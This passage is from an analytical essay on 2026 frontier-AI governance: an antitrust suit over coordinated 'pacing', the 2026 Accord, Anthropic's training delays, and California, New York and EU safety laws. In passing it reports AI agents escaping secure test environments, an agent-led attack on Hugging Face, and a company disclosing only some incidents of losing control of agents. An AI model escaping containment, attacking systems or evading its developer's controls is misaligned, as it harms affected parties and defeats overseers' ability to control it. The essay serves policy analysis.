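Lehane was describing talks about safety, and nothing in the published account shows that the three companies discussed how fast to train or release models. He compared them to airlines, which can help one another avoid accidents without agreeing to fly less often. For AI developers, however, the subjects overlap, because discussing how long to test a dangerous model also means discussing when to sell it.

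The government support that Amodei's second step needed looked unlikely from the start. On 14 September, President Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax" in a series of social media posts.

### The lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent every other paying subscriber to those services in the United States. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok and is called xAI in the 2026 Accord.

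The plaintiffs claim that these four rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want treble damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

The complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance and Lehane's briefing as confirmation. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that the complaint includes no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

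The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. The dispute is therefore partly about who should be allowed to decide on a slowdown.

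The defendants didn't immediately comment on the suit. No formal answer or ruling seems to have become public by early December.

### Could the plaintiffs win?

An illegal agreement is still illegal when it is announced openly, but the plaintiffs have difficulty showing what these companies agreed to do. The only specific proposal Altman accepted was embedded evaluators, which wouldn't by themselves delay any product. He supported pacing but gave no rate, start date or end date. Amodei had also written that the part of his plan limiting speed would need government help, so his essay is hard to read as an offer that a rival could accept immediately.

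According to Stan, the complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. This inference seems weak to me. The two statements came from different companies, and Altman's, as the Associated Press quotes it, was about consistent safety requirements and did not mention pace. A company may also ask for permission because it hasn't acted yet.

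The private talks are probably more useful to the plaintiffs than the public replies. If notes from those talks showed the companies comparing training schedules or release dates, the case would be much stronger. But plaintiffs normally get such records only after a case survives a motion to dismiss, and to survive one, the complaint has to contain facts that make an agreement plausible.

There is also little evidence that the alleged agreement caused a slowdown. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay was published, and no developer seems to have announced a delay because of it by then. OpenAI had paused some training in the summer, but that followed the attack by its own agents. An agreement can be illegal before anyone carries it out, but customers who want damages must show that it cost them something.

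The plaintiffs allege that the agreement made subscriptions less valuable. Suppose it delayed a better model by two months, and the model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. Each would have lost $10, or $30 after trebling, and a million subscribers could claim $30 million. To prove even that small loss, the plaintiffs would need to show when the better model would otherwise have been released and that the agreement, rather than a failed safety test, delayed it.

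A court order might be easier to justify, because plaintiffs can seek one to prevent a threatened loss. But it would achieve less, since each company could still slow down on its own.

### What the Accord left of the plan

All four defendants signed the 2026 Accord eleven days after the suit began. Huang, who had opposed Amodei's proposal, also signed. The Accord requires controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

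The Accord best preserved the first of Amodei's three steps, by requiring an external auditor or evaluator at each company. It left out the joint limits in the second step. The third made a little progress outside the Accord. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help in an emergency but wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

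On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, but Altman also said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private may reduce investor pressure to release models quickly, but it doesn't require OpenAI to release them more slowly.

### Did any company change its pace?

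Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Google soon limited access to Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies were responding to problems with particular models or systems, and neither presented its decisions as part of a joint slowdown. No comparable delay at xAI seems to have become public.

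Anthropic provides the best evidence of a deliberate change of pace. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security work hadn't progressed enough. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Parekh adds that the pause will last until Anthropic improves the classifiers that guard against misuse.

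The six-week delay could use up a large part of a company's lead, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following them. These transfers may slow its capability research for longer than the postponed start does. Anthropic reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

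A second measure attracted more attention but probably has less effect. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for capability research. Safety and security staff can use the model immediately, which gives them a small head start.

Capability research continues during the wait because researchers still have the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their work 20 percent faster. In 14 days without it, they would do the work that would take 11.7 days with it, so the wait would set them back only about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the delay would be seven days.

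Amodei proposed a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. On the same 20 percent assumption, that would delay each developer by 10 to 15 days per model. Comparing the proposed wait with Anthropic's own 14-day wait gives a rough idea of how much less Anthropic will do alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do it too. The comparison is rough because Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

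The *Buist* plaintiffs can cite the November measures as an actual delay, which they didn't have in September. But Amodei described the measures as voluntary and unilateral, and section 1 covers only agreements. The measures also weaken the petition's claim that no company can slow down alone, at least when the delay lasts only weeks. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early that day, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

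### A real opening or self-interest?

Some observers saw the September exchange as a rare chance for cooperation. Reece, who generally preferred OpenAI's products, wrote that Altman and Amodei "don't agree on very much" and that their agreement felt big. The writer Venkatesh Rao, who wanted fast progress, was also supportive. His *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) argued that slower development would be smoother and therefore faster in the end. A serious accident could delay the industry more than a few weeks of extra testing would.

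In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to like a rule that slows everyone down. Amodei gives this suspicion some support in his essay by promising that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Anthropic's November measures included delaying its next model before its rivals had agreed to anything, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted only protection from competition. The measures provide much less evidence about the motives of OpenAI, Google and xAI, which endorsed pacing in September without announcing a similar step.

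Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. This assumes no progress during the waits. If research continued and a new model sped it up by 20 percent, the delay would be about 14 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's hope of leading by example, arguing that a developer leads most effectively when it is ahead, but that staying ahead also pushes its rivals to go faster.

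Karpf's main objection is that he doubts the industry should regulate itself at all, even if everyone involved is sincere. By November, Amodei had moved some way towards that view. In his first essay, he had asked the government to allow companies to talk to each other. In his second, he asked for a law letting government or licensed testers block a model's release, or even its training.

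## How do laws change the choice between joint and separate commitments?

A law can require the same safeguard of every developer, so companies don't have to trust their rivals to adopt it and don't need an antitrust exemption to comply. California and New York make each large developer publish a safety framework and follow it, which lets the state enforce a company's own policy. The European Union also sets much of what a framework must contain, partly through a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. Illinois has a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

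The table compares the three main laws. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Makers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
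| Who chooses the safeguards | The company | The company | The company, following steps set by the Code |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
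| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Penalties by early December 2026 | None apparent | Not yet in force | None apparent |

### California and New York enforce what companies write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use of its models. The law sets no thresholds itself. A company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so it could apparently comply by explaining that it seldom uses outside assessors. But it must follow the framework it publishes. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

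The law also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new frontier model, a deadline the joint promises left open to argument. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now risk a fine if the model was large enough to be covered. Google might still defend the delay by calling the release experimental, because the law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

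Only large developers face these fines. A well-funded start-up with no sales could train the world's most capable model without having to write a framework. It would still have to publish a basic report at release and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. The state also keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so a developer can't use them to check whether a particular rival is complying.

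New York's law became more like California's during negotiations. Governor Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version has lower fines and no third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

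Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that the two states require as identical. However, the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds a requirement that companies describe their practices "in detail", which might make a vague framework harder to defend. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by the developers, that can add reporting requirements without a new law. The text doesn't let the office set a minimum level of safety.

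### The incident that California's law missed

The July attack on Hugging Face was the kind of event that the California law might have been expected to catch. But the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
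- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody died in the attack, and no reported damage came near $1 billion. Whether the incident fits the last category is arguable, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it triggered no disclosure rule. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called its narrower scope a mistake. New York's law uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline wouldn't have helped.

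In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. Critics could see this as a leading company trying to burden smaller competitors. The request also fits the logic of a race to the bottom, because OpenAI was already paying for extra monitoring after the attack and a wider law would make its rivals pay for similar work.

California then moved towards stricter rules. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would bring California closer to the European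 design.

### What the European Code adds

Under the AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the company signs any agreement. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them in more detail. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners.

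The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. A signatory may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has set out in advance. This is close to the duty to stop that companies accepted in Seoul. The main difference is that a signatory must explain its criteria and judgement to the Commission's AI Office, which can question both.

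The Code is therefore a joint commitment backed by a regulator. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed in 2025, though Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

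Meta gained less by refusing to sign the EU's code of practice than it would have by refusing a purely voluntary agreement. A company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it meets the AI Act's requirements in some other way, and can expect more requests for information. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright, the parts of the code it didn't sign. Signatories have a more predictable way to show compliance, and the Commission can count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine.

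The Commission couldn't fine companies under these rules until 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025. It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will judge a company's own criteria for acceptable risk.

### When does a law stop the race to the bottom?

A large enough fine can make restraint the better choice for a developer whatever a rival does, as can lawsuits and lost customers. But a legal duty doesn't change developers' incentives much if breaking it costs little.

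Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of tests that it had promised. If California imposed its maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the company would still be $49 million ahead. The European maximum would be $900 million, which would leave the company $850 million worse off. Actual penalties could be very different, since California can fine a company for several violations and the Commission can impose less than the maximum. Still, of the two maximum fines, only the European one would outweigh a large commercial gain from one broken promise.

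Rivals also have to face legal consequences for skipping the same safety measures. Suppose company A writes that outside experts "will" test every model for four weeks, while company B writes that it "may" consult outside experts. If both skip the tests, only A has broken the California law. The law makes A's promise more credible, but also gives A a reason to copy B's wording. A law that required four weeks of outside testing from both would remove that reason.

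The European Code falls somewhere between these cases. It requires signatories to cover the same risks and follow the same steps, but each one decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Have companies written vaguer policies?

There is some evidence that companies loosen their own commitments when a law is coming, but it is hard to interpret. In the clearest example, xAI changed "will" to "may" in its commitments shortly before California's bill became law. However, xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice at about the same time, so it was accepting firmer duties in Europe while loosening its own text.

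Companies can also keep their voluntary promises separate from the commitments a state can enforce. In December 2025, shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate document about its legal duties. This separation lets a company keep ambitious goals in the voluntary document without risking a fine each time it misses one. The danger is that people may know the voluntary promises better than the ones the law enforces.

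The separation may not fully protect companies. California's law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a voluntary policy could qualify. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages such risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Eight weeks after the California law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The law is probably not the main reason, since Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in another document and gave other reasons for the change. Some companies have tightened their rules or practices since January, including Google in April and OpenAI in August. Making promises enforceable hasn't stopped companies from strengthening them, although outsiders can't see any promises that lawyers removed from drafts.

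In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the California law, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Disputes like this depend on how people interpret the company's own framework, so a company with clearer rules is easier to accuse.

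### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and misled the public about its safety practices, and he is asking a court to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also says the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

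The suit shows that older laws can also give voluntary statements legal consequences. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The total would be about $265,000 if a court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, but $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers. Bonta also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and these could matter more than the money.

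However, a lawsuit is a poor way to place the same burden on all developers. OpenAI's spokesman said the case appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Rivals may become more careful after seeing the case, but a court order would bind only OpenAI.

The case could also lead companies either to disclose more or to write fewer blog posts about safety. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a small amount of other material.

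### Federal measures in 2026

The federal government has relied on formally voluntary arrangements. The June 2026 executive order on early access to new models stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

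Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the administration's framework amounts to licensing in practice. That seems fair, since a company can refuse to cooperate but may then lose the ability to sell its model. The framework could slow a race, because officials can hold back every leading developer. But The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. If the terms are secret, a company can't tell whether its rivals face the same ones.

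A bill that would have made review mandatory failed to pass the Senate on 29 September, the day six companies signed the 2026 Accord.

In December 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The California law does not apply where federal law overrides it. A single national standard would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but if it were weaker than California's, it would lower the minimum requirements for all of them.

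### Should safety commitments stay voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to how quickly the technology changes. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, a pace legislatures would struggle to match. Lawmakers may require the wrong tests if they act early, or act too late if they wait. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, presents the California law as a partial answer. Under this approach, companies design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, government bodies check their claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

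In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws first because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how the dangers would appear or how to test for them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules modelled on aviation. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Such rules would solve the problem of vague company policies, but they would require a regulator able to judge the tests and independent enough not to favour particular companies.

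Critics of voluntary commitments worry that they give governments an excuse not to legislate. The White House presented its 2023 commitments as temporary, but three years later Congress still hasn't passed a comparable law, and the 2026 Accord is less definite about the need for one. The Senate bill's failure on the day of the signing fits this worry, but opponents of regulation might have blocked the bill even without the Accord.

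State laws provide some evidence on the other side. According to both the California and New York texts, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but the resulting disclosures were inconsistent. Legislators could therefore copy a working model and fix a known weakness. Even so, California's requirement did not begin until 27 months after Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.
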